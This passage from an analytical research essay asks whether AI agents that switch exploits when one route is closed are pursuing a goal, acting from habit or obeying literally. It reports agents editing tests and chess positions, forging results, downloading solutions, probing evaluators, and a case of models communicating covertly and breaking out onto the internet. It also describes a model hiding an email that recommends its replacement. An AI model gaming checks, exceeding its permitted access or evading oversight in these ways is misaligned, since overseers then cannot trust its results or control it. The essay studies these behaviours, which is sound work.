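Lewin's version is a problem for the rival explanation. The position file is equally editable in every run, but o3 tends to edit it when told to win and does so much less often when told to win without cheating. If the file is inviting only to an agent that is trying to win, the rival explanation depends on the goal it was supposed to replace.

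The words of the prompt and the file might together act as one cue. Language models are trained on many stories in which someone faces a hopeless contest, finds the controls unguarded and changes the result. A prompt about a powerful opponent and a directory with an editable board may be enough to trigger a similar continuation, without any representation of the win guiding the choice. On this account, adding "Please don't cheat" would change the story and therefore its continuation.

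This account can explain nearly everything in the rewording experiments. It is less able to explain behaviour that depends on whether an exploit works, such as the OpenAI models changing their method when the tests contradicted each other. An agent that was only completing a familiar story should overwrite the position file just as readily after learning that the game no longer reads it.

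## What agents do when a route is forbidden or closed

A ban, such as an instruction not to edit a file, gives the agent information about what the user wants but leaves the exploit working. Making the edit useless is a closure, which stops the exploit from working and usually gives the agent no such information. A substitution test checks whether an agent that loses its preferred route reaches the same end by another, so it needs a closure. The chess experiments used only bans, and the closures come from programming tasks.

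### Telling o3 not to edit the board

A 2025 adaptation of Palisade's chess experiment tested "Please don't cheat" and two narrower requests. One was not to modify the board, and the other was not to intentionally manipulate the environment, which also includes the engine and the game's program. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Request added | o3: hack | o3: unclear | o3: neither | o1-preview: hack | o1-preview: unclear |
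|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 10% | 18% | 16% | 22% |
| Don't modify the board | 25% | 40% | 35% | 4% | 13% |
| Don't manipulate the environment | 16% | 39% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Don't cheat | 12% | 24% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

Asking o3 not to modify the board eliminated about two-thirds of its hacks. o3 may have been able to find other exploits but understood the request to rule them out too, since someone who asks an agent not to rearrange the pieces presumably doesn't want it to swap their engine for a weaker one either.

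o3 hacked about twice as often when the request mentioned only the board as when it ruled out cheating in general, which suggests that o3 sometimes took the narrower request literally. The researchers noticed that o3's attempts under the two narrow requests were more hesitant and often more elaborate, as one would expect if it was avoiding the simplest exploit and looking for another. In one run with the request about the board, o3 played normally for about 15 steps, then decided to search the game's program for an input that would win immediately.

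The percentages aren't enough to establish how often o3 switched to another route when asked not to edit the board, but they allow a rough calculation. In Palisade's games, about 84% of o3's hacks seem to have been attempts to rewrite the board. If that was also true in the adaptation, o3 tried to edit the board in about 60% of runs without a ban and tried something else in about 12%. If o3 then obeyed the request about the board completely, the 25% of runs that were still hacks all used other routes. The share of board edits replaced by other hacks would be (25 − 12) / 60, or about 0.2. It would be lower if o3 sometimes edited the board anyway.

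But the unclear runs, in which o3 only planned or hinted at a hack, rose from 10% to 40%. If all of them were working toward a different exploit, the share would be about 0.7. Runs stopped after 20 steps, and an elaborate exploit takes more steps than overwriting one file, so some may have run out of steps. To find out, someone would have to sort the runs by what o3 tried to change.

### Telling o3 not to copy the reference solution

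When the same researchers turned METR's fine-tuning task into a single question, o3 proposed an exploit in nearly every reply. Most requests added to the question barely changed this, but o3 proposed exploits far less often when asked not to cheat or bypass the task, "for example by copying reference solution". The researchers read these replies and confirmed that many contained no exploit.

The researchers were puzzled that naming this exploit in the request worked better than a bare "don't cheat". They thought that copying the reference solution was common in other tasks but irrelevant in this one. Their own example contradicts this. In a reply they had picked at random, o3 planned to copy the reference model into the folder meant for its own trained model. The request may have worked better because it named an exploit that o3 was actually using.

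o3 still had other exploits available. It could have tampered with the scoring function, which the researchers describe as another common exploit on this task. It could also have trained for only a few steps and relied on the loose limit on the difference between the models, as Claude Opus 4 proposed in one reply. That o3 often proposed honest work instead counts slightly against substitution. But the request also told it not to bypass the task, which rules out these exploits too, so o3 may have been complying.

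In another request, the researchers named both common exploits, asking o3 to do the task properly and not "just copy the weights or modify the scoring function". They mention only one exception to o3's near-constant hacking, which implies this request had little effect. o3 may have found a third exploit or ignored the ban, and the published examples don't show which. The contrast suggests that naming an exploit isn't enough to stop it, and that small differences in wording can matter a lot.

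### Forbidding edits to the tests, then undoing them

*ImpossibleBench* closed one route and forbade another. Its tests contradict the written task, so honest work can't pass them, much as honest play can't beat Stockfish. The prompts also told agents not to modify the tests, but when the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated, they usually modified them anyway. GPT-5 and o3 also used exploits that left the tests unchanged, which Zhong and colleagues call creative workarounds that technically comply with the ban. But the experiment had no version without the ban, so the ban may not be what led GPT-5 and o3 to these exploits.

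To prevent test editing, Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and undid any edits before scoring. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. If Opus 4.1 had switched freely to other exploits, its cheating rate should have held up, so it seems to have switched little. It may not have known other ways to cheat, although the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 used one at least once, writing a program that counted how often a test had called it. Or Opus 4.1 may have been willing to correct a test that looked wrong but not to rig a comparison.

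Exploits that didn't depend on editing the tests continued. But the results for read-only tests give only each model's overall cheating rate, so they don't show whether GPT-5 and o3 used those exploits more often than before.

### Cutting off the network

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA came closer to a proper substitution test. They gave three models software problems that people had already solved in public projects. An agent could try to download the published solution, find it in the project's version history, find a newer copy on the computer, or write it out from memory if it had seen the code in training. The researchers had removed the solution from the version history and the files, so only downloading and memory were likely to work.

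Each task was run three times with network access and three times without. A panel of three language models then judged which exploits each agent had attempted. The table covers 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Each cell shows the percentage of runs in which the agent attempted the exploit, first with network access and then without.

| Exploit attempted | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
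|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the solution | 30 → 25 | 65 → 58 | 68 → 66 |
| Searching the version history | 34 → 38 | 18 → 31 | 20 → 39 |
| Reconstructing it from memory | 27 → 44 | 24 → 44 | 33 → 57 |
| Anything else, such as searching files | 14 → 27 | 20 → 37 | 34 → 55 |
| At least one of these | 61 → 59 | 85 → 83 | 90 → 91 |

Closing the network hardly changed how many runs included an exploit attempt, but all three models tried the remaining routes more often. The closure probably caused the increase, since the tasks and the prompt were the same. Download attempts stayed common because an agent usually discovers the closure by trying to use the network.

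The agents succeeded less often than they tried. With the network open, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next successfully used downloaded material in 64% of runs. With it closed, the model successfully used memory in 34% of runs, up 13 points from 21%, so the share substituted was 13/64, or about 0.2. The share was also about 0.2 for GLM-5.3-Flash and about 0.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These figures are uncertain because it is hard to tell a remembered solution from an original one. In a sample of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's runs without network access, human reviewers agreed with the panel only 70% of the time about whether an exploit had succeeded.

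Two of the models replaced the closed route more with honest work than with other exploits. When the network closed, the share of runs that solved the task without a successful exploit rose from about 18% to 51% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and from 24% to 57% for GLM-5.3-Flash. It rose from 45% to 56% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had downloaded less. Each model's overall success rate fell by only 9 to 13 percentage points.

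On a second benchmark of 113 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved very differently. Downloading had worked in only 11% of its runs, but successful use of memory rose from 3% to 24% when the network was closed, which gives a share of about 2. Closing the network may have prompted the agent to use memory, which it had been neglecting. The panel may also have misjudged some of these runs, since its members disagreed about success in a quarter of them. The other two models rarely tried to use memory on this benchmark, and none of their exploits succeeded once the network was closed.

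In these results, agents switch methods when one stops working, but the methods are closely related. Downloading a solution, recalling it and searching the version history are all ways of getting an existing answer. If a route is identified by what it acts on, an agent that tried all three might be looking for one stored answer in several places, which is a smaller change than going from editing a chess position to replacing the engine.

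The results also don't show whether the agents reasoned their way to each method or had learned where answers tend to be. Searching the version history never succeeded, yet in one condition DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried it in 61% of runs. The agent couldn't know the history was empty until it looked, so searching there was a sensible way to pursue a passing solution. A habit of searching there would explain the behavior equally well.

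Banning the exploits affected attempts much more than closing the network did. Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction that forbade these exploits by name, ruled out any other loophole, and warned that they would discard a solution if the agent had sought outside help. With the network open, the share of runs with an attempt fell to between 10% and 14% on the 300 tasks. Such a warning gives an agent good reason to stop, whether it is trying to get its solution accepted or simply following instructions, and closing the network doesn't give it that reason.

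The ban lowered the agents' success rate little more than closing the network did. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved 77% of tasks when the ban was in place and the network was open, the same as when there was no ban and the network was closed. Evidently, it could solve many of the tasks without the downloaded material it had been using.

### Hardening tasks that agents can solve honestly

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Honest solutions were available, and the prompt didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman sorted the exploits into six categories:

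- **Leakage:** taking the answer from information that isn't meant to be part of the task
- **Tampering:** changing the code or files that affect the evaluation
- **Sequence manipulation:** skipping required steps, for example by forging their results
- **Proxy gaming:** satisfying a shallow check without doing the work it stands for
- **Special-casing:** writing a program that handles only the visible test cases
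- **Denial of evaluation:** making the scoring crash or run out of time

The categories partly match the routes described so far. Leakage usually involves a stored answer and tampering usually involves the scoring code, but sequence manipulation describes how an agent cheats more than what it changes.

Thaman then hardened the tasks by hiding files that could give away answers, protecting the scoring code and checking submissions more strictly, varying file names or intermediate values, and verifying each step. Together these measures cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after.

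Many cases probably resembled one of Thaman's examples, in which o3 had to find certain request identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight actions, but o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two actions. When the hardened version removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly. If o3's goal was a correct submission, it could still reach that goal through honest work, whereas an agent trying to beat Stockfish at chess can't win by playing honestly.

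The steady success rate is weaker evidence than it seems that agents returned to honest work. Thaman measured success by recomputing the results with hidden data, which should catch most invented results. An agent that made up its results would therefore usually have failed before the hardening too, and if it kept failing afterward, the success rate would not change. The steady rate best supports a switch to honest work among agents that had been copying correct answers.

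Thaman also applied each measure on its own, and the exploit rate fell to between 3.8% and 5.2%. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, while all four measures together reduced the rate by 5.7 points. This counts against widespread switching between exploits. If agents had moved to another exploit when one was closed, each measure alone should have had little effect, and all four together should have reduced the rate by much more than the sum of the separate reductions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the measures overlap. Hiding files and protecting the scoring code, for example, can both block the same exploit, which would inflate the sum even if some agents had switched. Counting the exploits in each of the six categories before and after each measure would be a better test.

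### Making honest work harder

Thaman also made harder variants of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and stricter checks. All 13 models used exploits more often on these variants. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had never used an exploit on the standard tasks, but used them in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on the harder ones.

Thaman interprets this as agents comparing the effort each route takes. The exploits were supposed to be as easy as before, but a typical honest solution now took 23 actions instead of 12. An agent that weighs different routes should turn to an exploit more often when the honest route takes more work. If agents were only reacting to tempting files, the difficulty of honest work shouldn't matter.

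But the harder variants also contained more decoys. These were probably files that might tempt an agent to cheat, since Thaman lists decoys alongside stored answers among the things that hardening hides from agents. Adding decoys could increase the exploit rate even if agents didn't weigh one means against another.

Longer runs are another problem. Suppose that every action has the same small chance of leading the agent into an exploit, whether or not honest work is going well. If p is the exploit rate on a task of 12 actions, the rate on a task of 23 actions would be

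1 − (1 − p)^(23/12)

The table compares this prediction with Thaman's results for four of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Predicted from length alone | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

For o3 and o1, the extra length could account for the whole increase. The increases for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are larger than predicted, but they are based on very few exploits. Thaman warns that small increases like Sonnet 4.5's aren't statistically significant on their own. The prediction is also rough, since 12 and 23 are medians for successful honest solutions, and a model that cheats may explore more or less. The results on the harder variants are consistent with agents weighing their means, but could also occur without it.

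Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *ImpossibleBench*, where agents cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Thaman's result. Honest work can't pass any of the altered tasks, so added difficulty doesn't lower its chance of success. It may make cheating harder, because the agent still has to understand the project well enough to make a cheat work.

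### Trying again after a failure

If agents turn to exploits because honest work has failed, they should do so more often when they have a chance to try honest work and see it fail. On the kernel task, o3 used exploits in about 20% of METR's full runs but proposed none when it had only a single reply, which gives this idea some support.

But a full run also lets an agent explore and test an exploit, which may matter as much as the chance to fail. In one of METR's kernel runs, o3 found the correct answer in the scoring code's memory, an exploit that would be hard to plan without trying anything. An agent doesn't need to fail before it proposes an exploit, though. On the fine-tuning task, o3 proposed copying the reference model in single replies, before attempting any honest work. An exploit that simple may be more attractive than honest work from the start.

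Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts more directly by letting agents submit several times and telling them which tests had failed. The average cheating rate on the larger software projects rose from 33% to 38%. Some of this small increase may have come from agents having more chances to get a cheat to work.

Agents also keep looking for existing solutions when there are none to find. *Coding or Cheating?* tested eight models on 20 difficult tasks from large software projects, with every later version of the code removed from each project's history and the network blocked. Each model ran each task three times, and nearly all the models searched for an existing solution on some tasks. They typically began with honest work and started searching when they got stuck. When the ordinary version history contained nothing useful, they examined the project's lower-level storage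 or searched the rest of the computer. Claude Opus 4.8, tested separately, did not search for existing solutions.

In one of these runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeatedly changed its method while trying to fix a fault in the Linux operating system. It looked for another copy of the source code on the computer, then guessed that it was working on a benchmark and that a later version might still be in the project's storage. After finding nothing there, it tried the network and the stored software packages. It finally went back to planning its own fix.

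After each failure the agents started a new search, like the frog exploring under the jar. But no version of the task had a solution left in it, so we can't tell how often an agent would have stopped after finding one. The paper suggests that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar persistence in its cybersecurity tests, where an agent must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text, within set limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to go beyond those limits. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer. They often tried several methods across an evaluation, and sometimes more than one in the same run.

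Several methods in one run are better evidence than several methods across different tasks, but it matters why the agent changed methods. AISI doesn't report how often agents tried a second method after the first failed. Their written reasoning may not explain the change, because it often left out the cheating. The tasks also reward persistence, since an authorized penetration tester would try one weakness after another. The agents may have carried that approach over to systems that were out of bounds.

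In one case, AISI accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, which in effect closed every legitimate route. The agent went well outside the task, running code on an external internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. This was a single run with no solvable version for comparison, so it shows how far an agent can go but not how often agents respond this way to a closed route.

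Qwen (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, saw new exploits appear while it was using reinforcement learning to teach a model to fix software. The team had removed the later versions of each project that would have given away the solution. Late in training, the agents began reconnecting projects to their online source or downloading the history by other means. The team then blocked commands that seemed to do this and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After reading transcripts, it concluded that the exploits had effectively stopped.

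This is weaker evidence of substitution than it sounds. Reinforcement learning changes the model throughout training. If one agent happens to download a solution and earns a high score, training makes later agents more likely to do the same, even if none of them noticed that an earlier route had closed. The stronger block also combined a closure with a ban, so it isn't clear which one stopped the exploits.

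Rogero cites the Qwen case to support the claim that agents often escalate when one way of cheating is closed. In this account, agents that can't find leaked answers turn to the test's source code, then look for workarounds if they lose access to it, then look for copies elsewhere, and in at least one case resort to cyberattacks. But these steps come from different companies' models in different situations, and no single agent is known to have taken them all. In the Qwen case, the last block seems to have worked.

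A case at OpenAI comes closer to escalation by the same agents. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to one another and later to control it. OpenAI discovered this in July 2026, removed their access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet. Because the models were still in training, reinforcement of whatever happened to work could have contributed to their finding a new route after the patch.

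## Habit, obedience or pursuit of a score

An agent that switches exploits after a patch may be pursuing the same end throughout, or training may have taught it each exploit separately. Premise 3 of the argument from equifinality requires the first explanation, in which a representation of the end guides the agent's choice of route.

Suppose training rewarded an agent for copying stored answers in some tasks and for altering tests in others. The agent could then have a set of habits and repeat whichever one its situation triggered, without representing any goal. This would make premise 3 false.

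Literal obedience is compatible with premise 3, but the goal comes from the user. An agent told to win gets a win recorded, whether or not the user would like the method, and it would drop that goal if the instruction changed. An agent pursuing a high score, or the approval of whatever grades its work, keeps that goal even when the instruction calls for something else.

All three explanations predict varied exploits. They differ in what should happen when an experimenter changes something.

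| Change | Habit | Literal obedience | Pursuit of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit visibly stops working | Keeps trying it | Looks for another way to do as told | Looks for another way to score well |
| New instruction, same scoring | Carries on as before | Follows the new instruction | Carries on as before |
| Same instruction, new scoring | Carries on as before | Carries on as before | Does what now scores well |

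A large enough set of habits could produce the same behavior as obedience or pursuit of a score, because training can attach different habits to different instructions. The predictions are therefore most useful when the agent is unlikely to have encountered the change in training.

### Taking away the value of the outcome

Psychologists who study animal learning distinguish habits from goal-directed actions with a procedure called outcome devaluation, which Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine did much to develop. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever and makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets.

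A rat that pressed the lever to get pellets now presses much less from the start, while a rat with a habit carries on pressing. The lever must deliver no pellets during the test, because a rat that kept receiving unwanted ones could learn from them to stop, even if it had been pressing out of habit. Moderately trained rats usually test as goal-directed, but long practice at one action can turn it into a habit.

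Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take the same distinction from the psychological literature. Habitual behaviour is relatively insensitive to the value of its outcome, while a goal-directed agent selects actions by their outcomes.

An agent with learned fallbacks could do well on a substitution test, which changes whether a route works, by moving from one exploit to the next. It should still fail a devaluation test, which makes the score no longer worth having, because it would keep using its exploits anyway.

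A score is harder to devalue than a food pellet, because an agent told that nobody will use its score may not believe it, or may take the remark as a hint about what the user wants. Two results described earlier come close to a devaluation test, but they support different explanations. A warning of disqualification sharply reduced o3's hacking on the fine-tuning task, as if losing the score mattered. In Vaid's teams, most agents copied a cheat even after reading that an audit had reversed its acceptance, which looks much more like habit.

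### Answers that did not exist

METR found that in many runs of its coding-contest task, the agent tried to write code to read the answers to the contest problems, wrongly assuming that they were available.

METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the agents might have learned the behaviour from reward hacking during training. It admitted that trying to read answers that don't exist may not really be cheating.

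These runs fit poorly with the view that agents use whatever exploit the environment presents. The task did contain an exploit, which o3 used when it replaced the evaluator, but in these runs the agents looked for answers that weren't there. A defender of the view could plausibly reply that the task itself was a cue, because public collections of contest problems often include solutions. But this reply attributes the behaviour to what the agents had learned about other tasks, which is close to the habit explanation.

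They also count against flexible pursuit of a score. An agent that chooses a route because it leads to a high score should have some evidence that it does, and looking through the files would have shown that there was nothing to read. Writing the code anyway is what we would expect from an agent repeating a trick that was rewarded in training.

But the mistaken search doesn't rule out a goal, because a person who searches an empty drawer for their keys still wants the keys. The agents' next step matters more, and METR doesn't describe what they did after failing to find the answers. If they went on to look for a different exploit, the mistaken search would fit a goal quite well.

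Failing to check first is also weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because an agent can have a goal and still be careless about finding out how to reach it. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks. The models could measure each block's height, but the readings were noisy. Most measured too few times to use their abilities fully, even though the goal was explicit and measuring was easy. These models were from 2025 or earlier and mostly ran without extended reasoning, so newer agents may be more careful.

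### Before and after reinforcement learning

If exploits come from training, models should exploit more after reinforcement learning than before it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, one model was a version of the other with further training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning.

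Three of the eight settings involved coding. In another, the model handles customer service and has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model exploits this setting if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In a different setting, a model sorting a user's email hides a message that recommends replacing the model with a better assistant.

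The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Averaged across the models, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the other settings.

The habit explanation predicts the larger rise in coding, because all the models had trained on mathematics and code. The rise elsewhere is some evidence of a more general aim, since solving equations gives a model no practice at withholding rating links. But some of the models had also trained on a broader set of tasks in which another model scored their answers, and they could have picked up habits of pleasing a rater there.

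The gap between 301% and 43% is also less informative than it looks, because both increases are relative to the models' starting rates. A rise from 2% to 8% is a 300% increase but only 6 percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 57% is an increase of about 43%, or 17 points. A rate that starts at 40% can't rise by 301%, because it would exceed 100%.

The comparison also did not hold ability constant. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that models without the reasoning training struggled to make progress in some of the complicated settings, and so could not exploit them. One of these settings was a data-entry task that they count as coding, so part of the 301% may reflect greater skill. In the pair with the smallest rise, the problem was that the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of two reasoning models and may have acquired some of their tendencies.

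The same researchers tested the role of habit more directly by varying how much models reasoned. If exploits are instinctive, they argued, more reasoning might make a model reconsider, whereas if exploits are deliberate, more reasoning should produce more of them. All six models compared exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models exploited as much or more with no reasoning at all. In the sales setting, where a model can reach its quota by recording invalid sales, the Claude models exploited less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited more.

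Thaman reports a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, used exploits 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the initial training to reinforcement learning, used them 13.9% of the time. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so V3's rate is based on very few exploits, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

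Thaman points out that the two models differ in all of their later training. V3's example answers may have taught it restraint that R1-Zero never learned. If so, reinforcement learning need not have taught R1-Zero to cheat. Results for DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with both example answers and reinforcement learning, give some support to this explanation. In the comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, R1 exploited only 56% more often than V3, although the tasks were different.

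Even a perfectly controlled comparison would not show what training had rewarded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in terms borrowed from population genetics. It predicts how common a behaviour will become from its initial frequency and how much more reward attempts with that behaviour earn than the model's other attempts. But those attempts can earn more reward without the behaviour being the cause.

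*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, on small language models. In its simplest form, the change in the average of a trait z over one round of selection is

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w is how strongly selection favours each individual, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov(w, z) measures how much w and the trait z vary together.

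In an invented example, an agent reads the scoring code in half its attempts. Careful attempts succeed more often and also involve reading more files. If training gives a weight of 1.2 to attempts that include reading the scoring code and 0.8 to the others, the average weight is 1 and the covariance between weight and reading the code is 0.1. The share of attempts that read the scoring code then rises from 50% to 60%, although reading it never helped an attempt succeed.

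An agent trained in this way would become more thorough and so find more loopholes. Its exploit rate could rise even if it had learned neither a habit of cheating nor an aim of scoring well.

### Obedience to the letter

The obedience explanation fits the chess experiments best. Palisade told its agents to win, and a forged position that makes Stockfish resign produces a win. An agent that edits the board in one run and replaces the engine in another may be doing what the user asked, by any means the user did not rule out. Its methods would still be equifinal, but the goal they share would come from the user.

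An agent can follow the wording of its instructions literally while knowing that the user would object. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, o3 recognised that it didn't. That doesn't rule out literalism, because a clerk who applies a rule to the letter may also know that whoever wrote it would be dismayed.

Researchers can separate obedience from pursuit of a score by wording their instructions to rule out the exploit. METR did this on the fine-tuning task by telling o3 not to cheat, and o3 planned hacks just as often as without that instruction. An agent that followed instructions literally could have complied with all of them by training the model honestly. In chess, a similar request removed most of o3's hacks. Obedience therefore explains much of o3's behavior in chess but little of its behavior on the fine-tuning task.

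Agents often explain their exploits as if they were following instructions. Thaman found that the agent's written reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes, and that this rationale frequently presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. In one episode, R1-Zero had to complete a five-step machine learning project. It read the program that checks submissions, worked out that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented results. It described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

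The task's wording required five steps, so R1-Zero wasn't obeying it literally, whatever its rationale. It fitted its work to what the checker would accept. This looks like pursuit of a score, though models encounter many automatic checks in training and could have learned the habit of reading the checker and supplying the minimum.

A cleaner experiment would make the instruction conflict with the scoring. In one version of the chess task, the agent could be told to win while the scoring code gave full marks only for a draw. An obedient agent would still try to win, and an agent pursuing the score would try to draw. An agent with a habit of editing the board would probably give itself a winning position.

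### What a model believes about its grader

Some models do try to satisfy a grader even when that means disobeying the instruction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a version of o3 that was told to produce a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

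They chose that example for its clarity, but anything in a prompt can pass for an instruction, so the model may have read the note about the grader as a correction. One of the settings used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues has the same weakness, because the prompt reveals that a wrong answer to a quiz question will score highly. Models can also recognise such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues quote one model that sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

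Højmark and colleagues, who work mostly at Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided the problem by changing what the model believed before it saw the task. They trained it on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, written as though some invented fact were true. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

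Their early attempts, which changed a belief about one party at a time, failed. A model that learned that graders liked a certain coding style might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. So the researchers gave each model opposed beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers single quotation marks and the company's leadership prefers double ones. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If R is the rate at which a copy uses single quotation marks, the measure is

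gap = R(grader prefers single) − R(grader prefers double)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used three such matters of style, which have no right answer, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law, included as a party the model had little reason to follow. That made 36 trained copies for each of four stages in a single training run of o3.

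The gap grew from the early stages to the late ones whenever the grader was one of the two parties, and changed comparatively little between the other parties. This is evidence against later stages simply being better at absorbing documents, which would have made them respond more to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

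Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of style. The model could finish a coding task only by promising a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool and then using it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
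|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is close to a devaluation test. The task and the tool were the same in both conditions, and breaking the promise still finished the job. Only the believed value of finishing the job had changed, and the late model nearly stopped breaking the promise. A habit of finishing tasks by any means should have persisted. Obedience to the company does not explain the result either, because the late model went against the leadership's wishes in both conditions.

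The trend is also the opposite of the one in rats, where long practice makes behaviour less sensitive to its outcome. This may be because a rat presses the same lever thousands of times, whereas o3 trained on many kinds of task, with graders that rewarded different things.

More evidence against narrow habits comes from two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. If they had learned only that trick, the training would not have made them more likely to follow a grader's preference about how to build lists. When Højmark and colleagues tested this, one model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without the training. The other model's gap rose from 2 points to 15. Learning one exploit had made both models more responsive to graders in general, though only slightly in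 the second case.

The o3 results come from one training run, without safety training, so they may not describe the o3 that METR and Palisade tested. The tasks were mostly short. At the early stage, training on either set of documents also had the side effect of lowering the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. The model always had the same two options, and the experiment measured whether beliefs about a grader determine which one it chose, whereas an agent looking for exploits has to find its options first.

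Premise 3 refers to something inside the agent, and there is some evidence about that. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal representations differ between environments that are easy to exploit and those that are hard to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to work against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The representation therefore has the kind of causal role that premise 3 requires. To support the premise fully, the same intervention would also have to change which exploit the model picks after its usual one stops working.

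### Why varied training may favour a general aim

A trick that works in only one environment gets reinforced only there, while working out what the grader checks and supplying it can earn reward almost anywhere. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops this idea with a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including the pursuit of reward.

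Suppose, with invented numbers, that a local trick starts with a weight of 0.01 and the general strategy with a weight of 0.0001, so the trick is 100 times as common. Each round of training doubles the weight of whatever it rewards. After 12 rounds in one environment, both weights have doubled 12 times, so the trick is still 100 times as common.

If the same 12 rounds are spread over six environments, each with its own trick, the general strategy overtakes the tricks. It still gets all 12 rounds and reaches about 0.41, while each trick gets only two and reaches 0.04.

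*Physics of RL*, an earlier paper on a toy model, reports a similar result. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even when it is very rare at first.

The argument assumes that the general strategy transfers well and earns about as much reward as each local trick. It also doesn't establish that the winning strategy will be reward-seeking. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic generalises across environments too, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Careful debugging is another skill that is useful in almost every environment. Varied environments should favour general strategies over local habits, but whether the general strategy is honest depends on how often dishonesty earns more reward than honesty in training.

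In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, what a model learns also depends on which strategies it explores first. A model that finds local tricks early may keep them because it never tries anything more general. The coding-contest agents looking for absent answers could be an example of this, and the late stages of o3 could be an example of the opposite. The same model can have both habits and a general aim.

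### Fixing the end before counting routes

A claim of equifinality depends on a claim about what the end is. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that behaviour can establish what that end is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), they consider a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. It would run through the maze in the same way with any of these goals.

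The chess agents raise the same problem. An agent that edits the board may be trying to get a win recorded, avoid a loss, carry out the instruction or satisfy whoever marks the game. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about training, arguing that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

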